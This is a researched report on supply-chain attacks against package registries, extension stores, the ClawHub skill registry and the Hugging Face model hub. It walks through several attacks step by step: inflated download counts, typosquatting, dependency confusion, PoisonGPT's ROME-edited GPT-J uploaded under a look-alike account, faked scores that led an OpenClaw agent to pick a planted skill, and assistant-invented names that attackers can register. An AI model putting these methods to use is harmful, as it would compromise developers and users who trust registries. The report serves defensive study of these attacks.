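Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, tested directly how stars affect downloads. They chose 100 packages at random from a set of 622 Python packages that had appeared on PyPI during one week in April 2023. They asked people they knew to star the GitHub repositories of all 100, and also bought 50 stars each for 25 of them. The bought stars all came from accounts about three weeks old.

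By the end of the experiment, the median repository in the group with bought stars had 69 more stars than the median in the untreated group. The median in the group that got stars only from acquaintances was 19 higher than in the untreated group. Neither group's packages gained significantly more downloads, a month later or at any of four later checks. The repositories didn't attract more forks, bug reports or code contributions either.

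In the other experiment, Shen and Sood inflated download counts. They wrote a script that downloaded each of 4,814 randomly chosen PyPI packages 100 times, and compared these with 19,102 packages they left alone. The extra downloads showed up in the official logs, but real downloads did not increase afterwards.

The result for stars is useful evidence against a large effect, because developers could see the stars and had little else to judge such new packages by. The result for downloads is much weaker evidence than its sample size suggests, because PyPI's package pages don't show download counts, so few developers could have noticed the change.

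Shen and Sood also kept the doses low in both experiments for ethical reasons, and they say they can't rule out an effect at the scale of a commercial campaign. With only 25 packages that got bought stars, they would have missed a handful of extra users. Those few users would matter little to a marketer, but just one with a large cryptocurrency wallet could justify an attacker's whole effort.

The increases were too small to move any of the repositories onto GitHub's trending page, so the experiments tested only whether a higher count influences people already looking at a project's page. In an earlier experiment that Shen and Sood cite, visible download counts in an artificial music market helped the songs already ranked highest. A fake count may have more effect when it changes what people see first.

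### Fake extensions on Open VSX

Open VSX is a registry of extensions for code editors, including the AI code editor Cursor. In June 2025, a Russian blockchain developer searched Open VSX for an extension to highlight code in Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. The developer installed a fake one and lost about $500,000 in cryptocurrency.

*Code highlighting with Cursor AI for $500,000*, a Securelist report from the security company Kaspersky, reconstructs the developer's search. The fake extension appeared fourth in the results with 54,000 downloads, probably an inflated figure, and the real one appeared eighth with 61,000. The developer picked the first result with a large number of downloads.

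Kaspersky has given two explanations for the fake's higher position. In its press text, carried by IT-Online, it says the attacker inflated the download count to get there. In its technical report, it instead says the fake ranked higher because Open VSX also considered how recently a publisher had updated an extension, and the fake's update was about two weeks newer.

The technical explanation is more convincing, because the real extension had more downloads and still ranked lower. The attackers' next attempt also supports it. Open VSX removed the fake on 2 July, and a day later they published another under the same name as the real extension, with a nearly identical publisher name. The new fake showed about two million downloads, more than 30 times as many as the real extension, yet ranked one place below it. Inflated downloads on Open VSX seem to have done more to make the fake look trustworthy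 than to move it up the list. This developer used the large download count to choose among the results.

Securelist identifies one victim and doesn't estimate how many others installed either version. SleepyDuck, a later fake Solidity extension, showed 14,000 downloads, but that count may also have been inflated, according to ThaiCERT's *Malicious VSX Extension "SleepyDuck" Found*.

Inflated counts also make it harder to tell how much damage an attack did. In October 2025, security researchers reported a campaign called GlassWorm, in which attackers used leaked publishing keys to put malicious extensions on Open VSX. Reports gave a figure of 35,800 downloads, but the Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) says this overstates the number of affected users because it includes downloads by bots and downloads the attackers generated to look popular.

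The foundation runs Open VSX, so it has better data than outsiders but also a reason to play down the harm. It didn't say how many real users there were, so any compromise rate calculated from the 35,800 downloads will be too high by an unknown amount.

### Two tests on ClawHub

In January 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly tested how much a fake download count could help a skill spread on ClawHub, a registry of skills for OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an AI agent that runs on the user's own computer. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells the agent how to do a task.

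O'Reilly published a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" and requested it repeatedly until its download counter passed 4,000. He told The Stack, a technology news site, that the registry did not limit requests or check for repeat downloads. The skill reached the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries installed it before O'Reilly ended the test. It did no harm. According to its text on OpenSkillIndex's *Awesome-openclaw-skills wed*, the original only sent an anonymous signal so that O'Reilly could count how often it ran. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* adds that users also saw a message saying they had been hacked harmlessly.

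A post on DEV Community puts the number of real users at only 16 developers in eight hours, or about one for every 250 fake downloads. This figure is second-hand, but it fits O'Reilly's own account. The fake downloads are easy to mistake for victims. MITRE (2026), a research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, reports that the test got "4,000+ downloads within a single hour" and doesn't mention how many real users followed.

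ClawHub then tightened its counter, and by March 2026 it limited requests and counted at most one download of a skill per user or address per hour. But researchers at the security company Silverfort found another way to raise the counter, which ClawHub's developers had left open to the public. They published a skill for managing email and calendars and gave it more than 20,000 fake downloads, which put it first in its category. ClawHub fixed the flaw within 24 hours of Silverfort's report.

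Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* reports about 3,900 executions of the skill in six days, in more than 50 cities and at several public companies. One user may account for many of these, since an agent may run an email skill many times a day. The researchers collected usernames and could have counted users, but they published only the number of executions. The spread across cities suggests at least several dozen real installations.

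Neither test included a similar skill with an honest count, so some of these people might have installed the skills anyway, drawn by the joke about Elon Musk or the usefulness of the calendar tool. Still, a new skill from an unknown publisher is unlikely to have reached so many places in six days from the bottom of the list. ClawHub placed skills with more downloads higher in its search results, so the fake downloads gave these skills an advantage that Shen and Sood's packages did not have. Hugging Face also lets people sort models by downloads, which makes it more like ClawHub than PyPI in this respect.

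Silverfort's researchers also asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent chose theirs and explained that it had the highest score. ClawHub calculated that score partly from downloads, so the fake downloads could mislead the agent even if it never saw the download count. This was one demonstration with one agent, so it doesn't show how often agents make this mistake.

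## How do misleading names work on package registries, and have naming rules stopped them?

Unlike fake popularity, a misleading name can work even if nobody looks at the package, because an installer fetches whatever package has the exact name it receives. Registries have introduced several naming rules to prevent this, and some of them block one trick completely. But no registry seems to have published a count of attacks or victims before and after a rule, so it is unknown whether the rules have reduced compromises or only changed the names attackers choose.

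### Lookalike names

Typosquatting relies on people entering the wrong package name. Someone who wants lodash, one of npm's most popular packages, but types loadsh gets another publisher's package.

Edit distance measures how close two names are by counting the fewest changes needed to turn one into the other. In the standard version, Levenshtein distance, each change adds, removes or replaces one character. Turning lodash into loadsh takes two changes, removing the d to get loash and then putting it back after the a. Damerau–Levenshtein distance also counts a swap of two neighbouring characters as one change, so these names are one change apart. This suits typing mistakes better, because people often hit two keys in the wrong order.

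Edit distance is a poor guide to which names confuse people. An attacker imitated python-nmap with nmap-python, which is many edits away but easy to mix up. In October 2019, npm removed 25 malicious packages with names close to js-sha3, which implements the SHA-3 algorithm. One of them, js-sxa3, was a single edit away, but *SpellBound* (Taylor, Vaidya and colleagues, 2020) points out that h and x are far apart on the keyboard and that a developer who wants SHA-3 is unlikely to misremember its name.

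Neupane, Holmes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Typosquatting*, collected 1,232 documented attacks on npm, PyPI and RubyGems (Ruby's registry) and sorted them into 13 types. They also searched npm for pairs of names that fit each type, and asked 64 people with programming experience how likely they were to mix up the names in a sample of these pairs. The last column below gives the share of pairs that at least two out of three people rated 4 or higher on a six-point scale.

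| Trick | Genuine name | Misleading name | Attacks | npm pairs rated confusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation changed | active-support | activesupport | 741 | 56% |
| Owner's prefix dropped | @cicada/render | cicada-render | 208 | 52% |
| Word added | dateutil | python3-dateutil | 30 | 44% |
| Part removed | urllib3 | urllib | 11 | 29% |
| Words reordered | python-nmap | nmap-python | 8 | 79% |
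| Grammar changed | serialize | serializes | 8 | 74% |
| Look-alike characters | jellyfish | jeilyfish | 8 | 39% |
| Similar meaning | bz2file | bzip | 5 | 31% |

Some attacks combine several tricks and are counted more than once. The survey left out one-character typos, such as crypt for crypto, which make up most of the attacks missing from the table.

Two campaigns account for most of the table. One attacker generated 722 RubyGems packages by changing the punctuation in names. The other campaign targeted developers who use Microsoft's Azure cloud service and contributed about 200 npm packages whose names left out the owner's prefix. Roughly 70% of the remaining 300 or so attacks were one-character typos. The totals therefore reflect what two attackers' scripts produced more than which tricks work best. Attackers rarely reordered the words in a name, although people found reordered names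 among the most confusing.

Neupane and colleagues argue that typos are the smaller part of the problem. Attacks other than one-character typos made up 82% of the total, or 43% without the RubyGems campaign. The 43% looks like a mistake, because 82% of 1,232 attacks is about 1,010, and subtracting the campaign's 722 leaves 288 of the other 510, or 56%.

A later analysis by Sonatype, a security company, found that typos played an even smaller role. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Move Past Typosquatting to Realistic Package Impersonation* reports that only 9% of 4,309 malicious packages relied on misspellings, while the rest had plausible names for plugins, settings or helper tools. Attackers may have changed their methods because registries and scanners got better at catching typos. But IQT's *Bewear Python typosquatting is about more than typos* had already found both typos and other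 confusing names on PyPI between 2017 and 2020, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

### How many people install them

Most misleading names seem to get almost no real installs. In July 2017, the account hacktask published about 40 malicious packages on npm, including crossenv, an imitation of the popular cross-env. By the end of the month crossenv had 679 downloads, but npm estimated that at most 50 were real installs, because mirrors had fetched each of its 16 versions. A new package typically gets 30 to 40 downloads from mirrors alone, and 27 of the 38 packages that npm listed had 50 or fewer in total.

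A misleading name can reach many more people if it stays up longer. Taylor and colleagues found that loadsh was getting 2,593 downloads a week, about one for every 10,700 of lodash's 27.7 million. Mirrors and robots could account for up to 350 of the loadsh downloads, based on npm's estimate of 50 a day, so most were probably real installs.

Many people who got loadsh hadn't made a typo themselves. At least 63 other packages listed it as a dependency, so anyone who installed one of those got loadsh automatically. Three of those packages' maintainers answered an email from the researchers, and all three had meant to use lodash. Loadsh contained no malware, but it was an old copy of lodash with a known security flaw that lodash had since fixed.

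An attacker on PyPI published a fake of the jellyfish package under the name jeIlyfish, with a capital I in place of the first l. It stole the keys that developers use to log in to other machines. *I Know What You Imported Last Summer* (Bagmar, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2021) reports that the fake survived for more than a year and had over 500 downloads. Downloads rose sharply after the attacker published a second package, python3-dateutil, which installed the fake as a dependency. That package imitated one that more than 21,000 others relied on, directly or indirectly.

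*A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* (Kaplan and Qian, 2021) cites an experiment in which typosquats received about 45,000 downloads over several months, though some of these may have come from bots.

### Dependency confusion

In dependency confusion, the attacker uses a package's exact name, so the attack doesn't require a typing mistake. The security researcher Alex Birsan disclosed the method in February 2021. It works against companies that keep some packages on a private registry and get others from a public one.

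1. A company writes an internal package, say acme-billing, and stores version 1.4 on its private registry. Nobody has registered that name on the public registry.
2. The name leaks. Birsan found private names in places such as the JavaScript files of public websites, because build tools sometimes copy a project's list of dependencies into the files they produce.
3. The attacker publishes a package called acme-billing on the public registry with a higher version number, such as 99.0.
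4. One of the company's machines asks for acme-billing. Its installer searches both registries, finds versions 1.4 and 99.0, and installs 99.0.
5. The attacker's code runs inside the company's network.

The installer wrongly treats a private registry and a public one, where anyone can publish, as a single source. It then picks the newest version, which would make sense if every copy came from the same publisher. *10th February 2021* (2021), an entry on Simon Willison's blog, points out that Python's installer, pip, combines registries this way when a user adds a second one with the option --extra-index-url. Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* gives the same explanation, including the installer's choice of the higher version number.

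Birsan used the method to get into 35 companies, including Apple, Microsoft, Netflix and Tesla, and earned $130,000 in rewards for reporting the flaw, according to Malwarebytes' *Researcher's audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021). Even companies with large security teams were vulnerable, though the count doesn't show what share of all companies were.

The companies had to fix their own settings, one project at a time. CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise* gives the example of replacing --extra-index-url with --index-url, which makes pip search only the registry the user names. The Hacker News' *PyTorch Machine Learning Framework Compromised with Malicious Dependency* (2023) says npm and other package managers have since begun to prioritize private versions.

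### The torchtriton attack

Almost two years after Birsan's disclosure, the same weakness affected PyTorch, a popular framework for building AI models. PyTorch's developers publish test versions, called nightly builds, on their own package index instead of PyPI. In December 2022, these builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which was on the same index.

Somebody registered torchtriton on PyPI and uploaded a malicious version. According to PyTorch (2022), people who used pip to install the nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the PyPI copy. It could collect login keys and personal files and send them to the uploader. PyTorch says PyPI "takes precedence" over other indexes, while Willison writes on his blog that pip chooses the highest version from any of them. Either way, users had typed the right command and had little reason to suspect anything.

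Wiz's *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI* reports more than 3,000 downloads of the malicious package, while TechRadar's *PyTorch hit by severe security compromise* reports more than 2,000. Wiz compares its figure with about 1.5 million downloads of the main torch package over the same period, a ratio of about 1 to 500. A compromise rate would have to be based on installs of the nightly build, because the stable versions of PyTorch were not affected, but Wiz does not give that number.

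The number of machines that lost data may also be well below 3,000, because the malicious code ran only when a program imported the triton module, which PyTorch says doesn't happen by default.

The uploader said it was a research project, apologised for collecting so much data and claimed to have deleted it. TechRadar notes that some experts doubted this account, because the code took login keys and tried to avoid detection. PyTorch renamed its dependency to pytorch-triton and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI so nobody else could use the new name.

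### Names that language models invent

Attackers can also exploit names made up by language models, which sometimes write code that uses packages that don't exist. If an attacker registers one of those names, a user who tries to install the package gets the attacker's version. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

Spracklen and colleagues made the best-known early measurement of how often models mention nonexistent packages, using 16 models from 2023 and 2024 to generate 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

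Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts in April 2026 on five newer models.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

DeepSeek, the only open model in the test, now invents packages about as rarely as the commercial models do. But the best rate is no lower than in 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo invented 3.59% of the packages it mentioned. GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest figure in the last column partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts.

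These rates are lower than the ones Churilov first published. Earlier versions of the paper counted some correct import names as inventions, because Python developers often install a package under one name and import it under another. For example, they install scikit-learn but write "import sklearn" in their code. The November 2026 version excludes those import names and checks the remaining names against the live registries, which lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

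The test did not cover agents that can look up packages. A lookup would reveal that a name was invented if nobody had registered it. But if an attacker had registered it, the agent would find a real package and might take that as proof that the name was right.

The five models had 104 invented names in common. These made up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but accounted for 42% of all mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker who registered a few of them could reach users of several companies' models.

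So far, few people have registered such names. After about six months, 25 of the 2,282 names (1.1%) existed on a registry. One had contained malware, which npm removed, and at least two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22.

The list of 104 names had accidentally been public for most of that time, and only one of the names was registered, so publishing the list had no visible effect. However, the study was so small that it could have detected only a large effect.

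The models suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the test, so the danger isn't only theoretical. But Churilov's figures don't show how often users install these packages.

### What each naming defence covers

| Defence | What it blocks | What it misses | Cost to honest publishers | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm's punctuation rule | New names that differ only in punctuation | Typos, added words, older names | Probably under 1% of names | No before-and-after count |
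| PyPI's normalisation and similarity check | Punctuation changes and some look-alike characters | Most typos, added or reordered words | Unknown | A count of blocked names only |
| Owner scopes | Copies inside somebody else's scope | Copies that leave the scope out | No names lost, but a longer name | No before-and-after count |
| Reserved names | The exact names on the list | Every other name | Small if the list is short | A count of blocked names only |
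| PEP 708 | Dependency confusion | Lookalike and invented names | No names lost, but some extra setup | No before-and-after count |

### npm's punctuation rule

npm introduced its rule in December 2017, a few months after the hacktask attack. It removes dots, hyphens and underscores from each new name and refuses the name if the result matches an existing package. Since react-native exists, nobody can now create reactnative or react.native, as npm's *New Package Moniker rules* explains. Packages that already existed kept their names. In 2020, object-assign and object.assign were both still in heavy use, with 17 million and 11 million downloads a week.

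The rule would have blocked crossenv, which npm considered the main danger in the hacktask attack. It would have missed mongose, which drops one letter from mongoose, and jquery.js, which adds two letters to jquery.

A similar rule on RubyGems would have stopped most or all of the 722-package campaign. In one RubyGems case, described in lecture slides by the research group ldklab, an attacker imitated atlas_client with a package named atlas-client to steal cryptocurrency. Only about 19 of the 510 attacks that Neupane and colleagues collected outside that campaign changed punctuation. This may be because npm's rule works, or because attackers preferred other tricks anyway.

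Neupane and colleagues also found 7,183 pairs of npm names in April 2022 that differed in punctuation, each pairing a popular package with an unpopular one. Many of these packages may be older than the December 2017 rule, so the pairs don't show that the rule failed. npm records when each package was created, so researchers could count how many such names appeared each year before and after the rule. That would show whether the rule reduced confusing names, but not whether it reduced the number of victims.

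npm has not said how many honest publishers the rule turns away. PyPI's names give a rough idea. Bagmar and colleagues found that 2,296 of 206,296 packages, or 1.1%, had the same name as another package if hyphens were ignored. Only the later package in each pair would have been refused, and many of those were probably placeholders that volunteers had registered for protection. The share of honest new names that such a rule refuses is therefore probably well below 1%.

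### PyPI's normalisation and similarity check

PyPI normalises package names by ignoring capitalisation and converting dots and underscores to hyphens, so atlas_client and atlas-client would refer to the same package. This helps users more than npm's rule does, because someone who gets the punctuation wrong still receives the right package.

But normalisation doesn't remove hyphens, so simple-crypt and simplecrypt are still different names. PyPI therefore runs a stricter check when someone creates a package. The check ignores punctuation and treats certain look-alike characters, such as l, i and 1, as the same. It would block jeIlyfish, but not mumpy (for numpy) or python3-dateutil.

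The only figure on how much these rules block comes from Churilov, who sent PyPI an early list of names that all five models had invented. PyPI's security team replied that its naming rules and prohibited names left 41 of the names on Churilov's list open to registration. That list had either 109 or 121 PyPI names, depending on which of the paper's two counts is right, so about two thirds were unavailable.

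This is encouraging, but it is a count of blocked names, and nobody knows how many of them attackers would have tried to register. A few belonged to existing packages, so no attacker could have registered them anyway.

### Why registries don't refuse every similar name

A registry that refused every new name within a few edits of an existing one would turn away a huge number of honest publishers. Bagmar and colleagues found that 41% of PyPI packages had names within three edits of another package's name. The problem is worse for short names. Taylor and colleagues counted 9,371 npm packages with three-character names, and there are only 17,576 three-letter combinations, so a new short name will almost always be close to an existing one.

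Taylor and colleagues got better results by looking for specific mistakes, such as swapped letters, and flagging a package only if it was unpopular and its name resembled a popular one's. Their tool, SpellBound, recognised about 60% of the typosquats that npm had previously reported. But it also flagged about 3% of all packages, counting those with a suspicious dependency, which is still a lot for a registry to refuse.

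The broader search by Neupane and colleagues flagged 210,741 npm packages, of which 168, or about one in 1,250, were known malware. The true share is probably higher, because npm had already removed many malicious packages before the search. Still, flagged packages were only three times as likely as unflagged ones to be known malware, which is too weak a signal to justify refusing a name.

Taylor and colleagues recommend warning users instead. Their tool, SpellBound, warns a user who requests loadsh that lodash has far more downloads, and lets the user choose whether to continue. It would interrupt about 0.1% of npm downloads and 0.5% of PyPI downloads.

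Attackers could evade this warning by faking downloads, because SpellBound never flags a package with at least 15,000 a week. Tenable's test showed that an attacker could fake that many on npm in about an hour, so the tool would need a count that is harder to inflate.

Some registries check for typos. The Rust language's registry, crates.io, uses a tool called typomania to detect them, according to *Typosquatting in package managers* (2025). On npm, three misspellings of lodash (lodas, lodah and 1odash) were registered when the article appeared in December 2025. They may be harmless placeholders, but npm's punctuation rule would not have stopped anyone from creating them.

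### Owner scopes

npm lets publishers put packages inside a scope, which is an owner's name with an @ in front, as in @cicada/render. Only the owner can publish there. A company that owns its scope on the public registry is also protected against dependency confusion for the packages inside it, because an attacker can't publish a public copy under the same full name.

Scopes also protect against some invented names. Four of the 104 names that every model invented were in the scope of Ember, a web framework, so no outsider could register them. These four accounted for 148 of the invented mentions.

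But a scope protects only people who type it. The attackers who targeted Azure developers published packages under the names of scoped packages, leaving out the scope. Neupane and colleagues found 4,247 pairs of npm packages that could be confused in this way. npm's punctuation rule doesn't prevent this, because cicada-render and @cicada/render differ by more than dots, hyphens and underscores.

Two owners can each have a package called json-stream under their own scopes, so npm recommends scopes to publishers whose package names it refuses. In a comment on *New Package Monikers*, a draft announcement posted by ashleygwilliams, one developer objected that scoped packages "are likely to get less adoption". Many of the most popular packages still have no scope, so people are used to typing names without one.

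### Reserved names

A registry or publisher can also claim a confusing name before an attacker does. Amazon registered 15 extra names on PyPI to protect its package aws-encryption-sdk. A volunteer project called The Guardians registered 1,083 names, mostly names of popular packages with the hyphens removed. Anyone who tried to install one got an error message with the correct name.

Bagmar and colleagues report more than 250,000 downloads for these placeholders. Some received a noticeable share of the traffic. For example, simplecrypt had 6,934 downloads, compared with 168,031 for the real simple-crypt. The total probably overstates human mistakes, although the researchers treat it as a lower limit. Mirrors download placeholders too, and the average was only about 230 downloads per name.

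Names of modules that come with Python are another obvious choice for attackers, because people sometimes try to install these modules without realising they already have them. Bagmar and colleagues cite an experiment in which packages with such names received nearly 500,000 downloads. They found 32 packages on PyPI that shared a name with a built-in module. Seven were legitimate versions for people using older releases of Python, and a complete ban would have blocked those too.

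Reserving names looks especially useful against packages that models invent. Excluding Ember's four, the names that all five models invented account for 2,551 mentions, or 40% of the total in Churilov's test. Registries could remove much of that risk by reserving about 100 names. They would have to update the list as models change, and the list wouldn't help against the thousands of rarer names.

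Placeholder packages registered under misspelled names can themselves put users at risk. The npm package buynan protects people who misspell bunyan by passing them on to the real package, but its owner could replace it with malware at any time. A copy of lodash called loadsh was apparently also meant as protection, but it gave people an outdated version with a security flaw. A placeholder that belongs to the registry and refuses to install avoids both problems.

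### PEP 708

PEP 708 is a 2023 proposal to change how Python installers choose between registries. If an installer finds the same name on two registries, it should stop with an error unless information on the registries confirms that both copies belong to the same project. The project's owner on PyPI can list its other locations, and the other registry can list the PyPI project it follows.

Under PEP 708, pip would have found torchtriton on PyTorch's index and an unrelated package with the same name on PyPI, and stopped instead of choosing one. The malicious version would not have been installed by default. The same check would stop the attack Birsan described on companies that use pip. It would not stop typosquats or invented names, because those usually exist on only one registry.

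PEP 708 doesn't refuse any names, but it can block legitimate installs. A company that keeps its own modified copy of a public package would get an error until someone added the right information to its private registry. The proposal also can't protect anyone until both registries and installers support it. Until then, a company can avoid the problem by setting pip to search only its private registry and using that registry to control which public packages are available.

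## How do misleading names work on model hubs?

An attacker on a model hub can copy a model's name exactly, because only the owner part of the full name is exclusive. Anyone can publish a second privacy-filter under their own account. In May 2026, attackers imitated openai/privacy-filter with a fake OpenAI model called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, according to heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository*.

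PyPI refuses a second package with the same name, but Hugging Face can't, because honest people reuse model names constantly. When a company releases a model, other people convert it to formats such as GGUF or train it further, and they keep the original name so that users can find the result. *ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such conversion, TheBloke/Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2-GGUF, had 92,000 downloads a month, and that there was a suspicious imitation of it under the owner name TheBlock.

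A matching model name is therefore no evidence of fraud, and users have to judge the owner instead.

### Look-alike owners

Huynh and Hardouin's *PoisonGPT* describes an early demonstration from 2023, in which they imitated EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open language models.

1. They downloaded EleutherAI's model GPT-J-6B.
2. They used ROME, a method for editing single facts in a model's weights, to make it answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the Moon.
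3. They uploaded the edited model to a new account called EleuterAI, without the h.
4. Anyone who made the same spelling mistake when loading GPT-J-6B would get the edited version, which answered other questions normally.

The trick needs no malicious code, so safetensors wouldn't have protected anyone and a malware scanner would have found nothing. Huynh and Hardouin also argue that benchmarks would miss the change, because the two models' accuracy on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, differed by only 0.1%. That is weak evidence, since ToxiGen doesn't cover the Moon landing, but no hub could check every fact that someone might edit.

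They don't report that the misspelling fooled anyone. They considered this trick easy to defend against because it relies on a user's mistake and only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to the real account. After they publicly admitted that the model was malicious, Hugging Face disabled the fake repository.

A look-alike account name can also be spelled correctly. The security company Protect AI scanned more than 500,000 models on Hugging Face and found accounts imitating Facebook, Visa, SpaceX and other well-known companies (*Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*). One was called facebook-llama, while the real account for Meta's Llama models is meta-llama. Someone who remembers that Facebook's owner makes Llama could easily choose the wrong one. The fake account offered a model with its own Python files, which contacted an outside server if the user had turned on trust_remote_code.

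Another account, alshaya, used the name of a large retail group. Its model sent the user's environment variables, which often include access keys, to an outside server. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged the file.

Some of these accounts may have belonged to security testers. The pseudonymous researcher 5stars217 (2024) guessed in *Practicalities of Malicious Models* that bounty hunters and hired testers were behind many of the malicious models then on Hugging Face. 5stars217 had seen some of their own test code appear in articles about malicious models.

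### Fake company organisations

The same researcher had found it more effective to register organisations on Hugging Face, which are accounts that several people share, in the names of companies that didn't have one (5stars217, 2023).

1. The researcher picked a company and created an organisation in its name. Hugging Face required only that nobody had taken the name, and didn't ask for an email address at the company.
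2. Engineers at the company found the organisation and asked to join.
3. The researcher let them in and gave them permission to upload.
4. Some of them created public or private repositories there. As administrator, the researcher could read and change anything they uploaded.

The researcher had planned only to make their own uploads look more credible, and was surprised when employees of several companies asked to join. This gives a big advantage to an attacker, who does not need to persuade a company to try a stranger's model if its staff have uploaded one they already use.

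An attacker who administered an organisation could also invite people by email instead of waiting for requests. The invitation came from Hugging Face, so it looked official.

5stars217 doesn't say how many companies or employees this affected, and nobody else seems to have tested it. The source is one person's account, written to accompany a conference talk.

The 2024 post proposes that Hugging Face require a matching company email address from anyone who creates an organisation. This would stop most fakes of this kind, but it would also turn away student groups and hobbyists who have no web domain. The post also suggests sending invitations from the inviter's address and looking for accounts that share a browser session. There is no public record of Hugging Face adopting any of these measures.

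### What a verified badge establishes

A verified badge requires control of a web domain, so someone who had only registered the name alshaya could not have verified it with the real company's domain. But a verified account can still host malicious files, and an attacker who logs in as one of its administrators can upload files under its badge.

Users can learn little from a missing badge, because so few organisations have one. In 5stars217's experience, not having a badge didn't seem to change how people behaved. The researcher was unaware that badges existed for most of the time spent on these tests.

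More seriously, Protect AI points out that the badge appears only on the website, so a program that loads a model by name cannot tell whether the owner is verified. Hugging Face could send the owner's status to the loading library, which would let a company configure its machines to refuse models from unverified owners. At present, a person has to visit the page and notice that the badge is missing.

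### Owner names that AI models invent

A coding assistant can also get the owner wrong. Nobody seems to have measured how often current AI models do this for Hugging Face. *Gorilla* (2023) reports that GPT-4 sometimes gave an unrelated GitHub name instead of a Hugging Face model name, but GPT-4 is long out of date. Churilov's test of invented names covered only packages.

The closest evidence comes from GitHub, where repositories, like models on the hubs, are identified by an owner and a name. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models the name of a repository without its owner and asked for the command to download it, repeating each request 100 times. The models named the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers for ten popular repositories created in 2025, but in only 0.9% for five famous ones created between 2013 and 2018.

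Spira and colleagues attribute the gap to training data. Their explanation is convincing because the few recent repositories that a model got right were older than its training cutoff. In 27% of the answers about recent repositories, the invented owner didn't exist on GitHub, so anyone could have registered it. Different models often invented the same owner, frequently by using the repository's name as the owner's name.

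The researchers registered one of these owner names and published a test repository under it. Six coding assistants then fetched the repository in 35% to 100% of attempts, depending on the assistant and the model behind it.

Looking the name up first prevented most of these mistakes. In 1,381 runs, one assistant found the right repository 93.4% of the time when it searched the web before downloading, and 0.9% of the time when it didn't.

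Spira and colleagues mention Hugging Face only as a possible target. The danger could be similar there, because a model released last week is also missing from every assistant's training data. But the rate could differ, since a wrong owner on Hugging Face may have an honest copy of the model. Researchers could settle this by repeating the experiment with newly released models and today's assistants.

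### AI Model Confusion

A user can also load a stranger's model without meaning to use the hub. Checkmarx's *AI Model Confusion* describes this flaw in the transformers library. The function that loads a model accepts either a hub name or a local folder path, and the two can look identical.

1. A developer trains a model, saves it in a folder called checkpoints and writes code that loads "checkpoints/some-model".
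2. The developer shares the code but not the model, which may be too large or private.
3. An attacker registers the owner name checkpoints on Hugging Face and uploads a model called some-model.
4. Somebody else runs the code. The library finds no such folder on their machine, so it treats the text as a hub name and downloads the attacker's model.
5. If the code turns on trust_remote_code, the attacker's Python files run on that person's machine. Otherwise, the person still ends up using the attacker's model.

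Checkmarx, a security company, compares this with dependency confusion on package registries. In dependency confusion, a public package can be installed even when the private one is available, but here a local model is always used if it exists. The developer who wrote the code is therefore usually safe, and the victims are the people who receive it.

A path is at risk only if it has exactly two parts, as hub names do, and doesn't start with "/" or "./", which mark it as local. The folder name also has to be free of characters that Hugging Face forbids in usernames, such as underscores. Checkmarx advises against relying on that last condition, since Hugging Face could change its rules.

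Checkmarx found the folder name `checkpoints` in an official code sample from a Fortune 500 company and `outputs` in code from a Fortune 100 company. The first company fixed its sample within a day. Checkmarx doesn't say how many projects it searched, so we can't tell from these examples how common the mistake is.

Checkmarx registered the name `checkpoints` and several similar names to keep them away from attackers. Hugging Face briefly locked Checkmarx's account for breaking the rules, then restored it. Other users already held names such as `pretrained`, `output` and `tmp`. Checkmarx saw no malicious activity from these users but couldn't tell why they had chosen those names.

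The simplest fix is to add "./" to the front of the path. Developers can also set local_files_only, which stops the library from contacting the hub for that model, or switch the library to offline mode for the whole program. Checkmarx reported the flaw to Hugging Face in October 2025. The hub's security team suggested further precautions, including a list of approved models for enterprise customers.

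These fixes all depend on developers knowing about the problem. Hugging Face could do more by reserving common folder names, which would barely inconvenience honest publishers. A few dozen names would probably cover a large share of the risk, though Checkmarx is right that no list could include every folder name. Hugging Face doesn't seem to have announced such a list.

### Reused owner names

In the attacks described so far, the model name in the user's code was wrong from the start. An attack can also exploit a name that was correct when the developer wrote it. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 security research group, explain in *Model Namespace Reuse* how this happens when a model's owner leaves Hugging Face. They use the example of an invented company, DentalAI, whose model toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images.

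1. Clinics and software projects write code that loads DentalAI/toothfAIry.
2. DentalAI deletes its account. The model disappears and requests for it fail.
3. Hugging Face makes the name DentalAI available again, and an attacker registers it.
4. The attacker uploads a malicious model called toothfAIry. Any code that still requests the old name now loads it.

The failed requests in step 2 give users some warning. Users get no such warning if another company buys DentalAI, and DentalAI transfers its models to the buyer's account before deleting its own. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so old code keeps working. When an attacker registers the old name and uploads a model there, the redirect stops and users get the malicious version without ever seeing an error.

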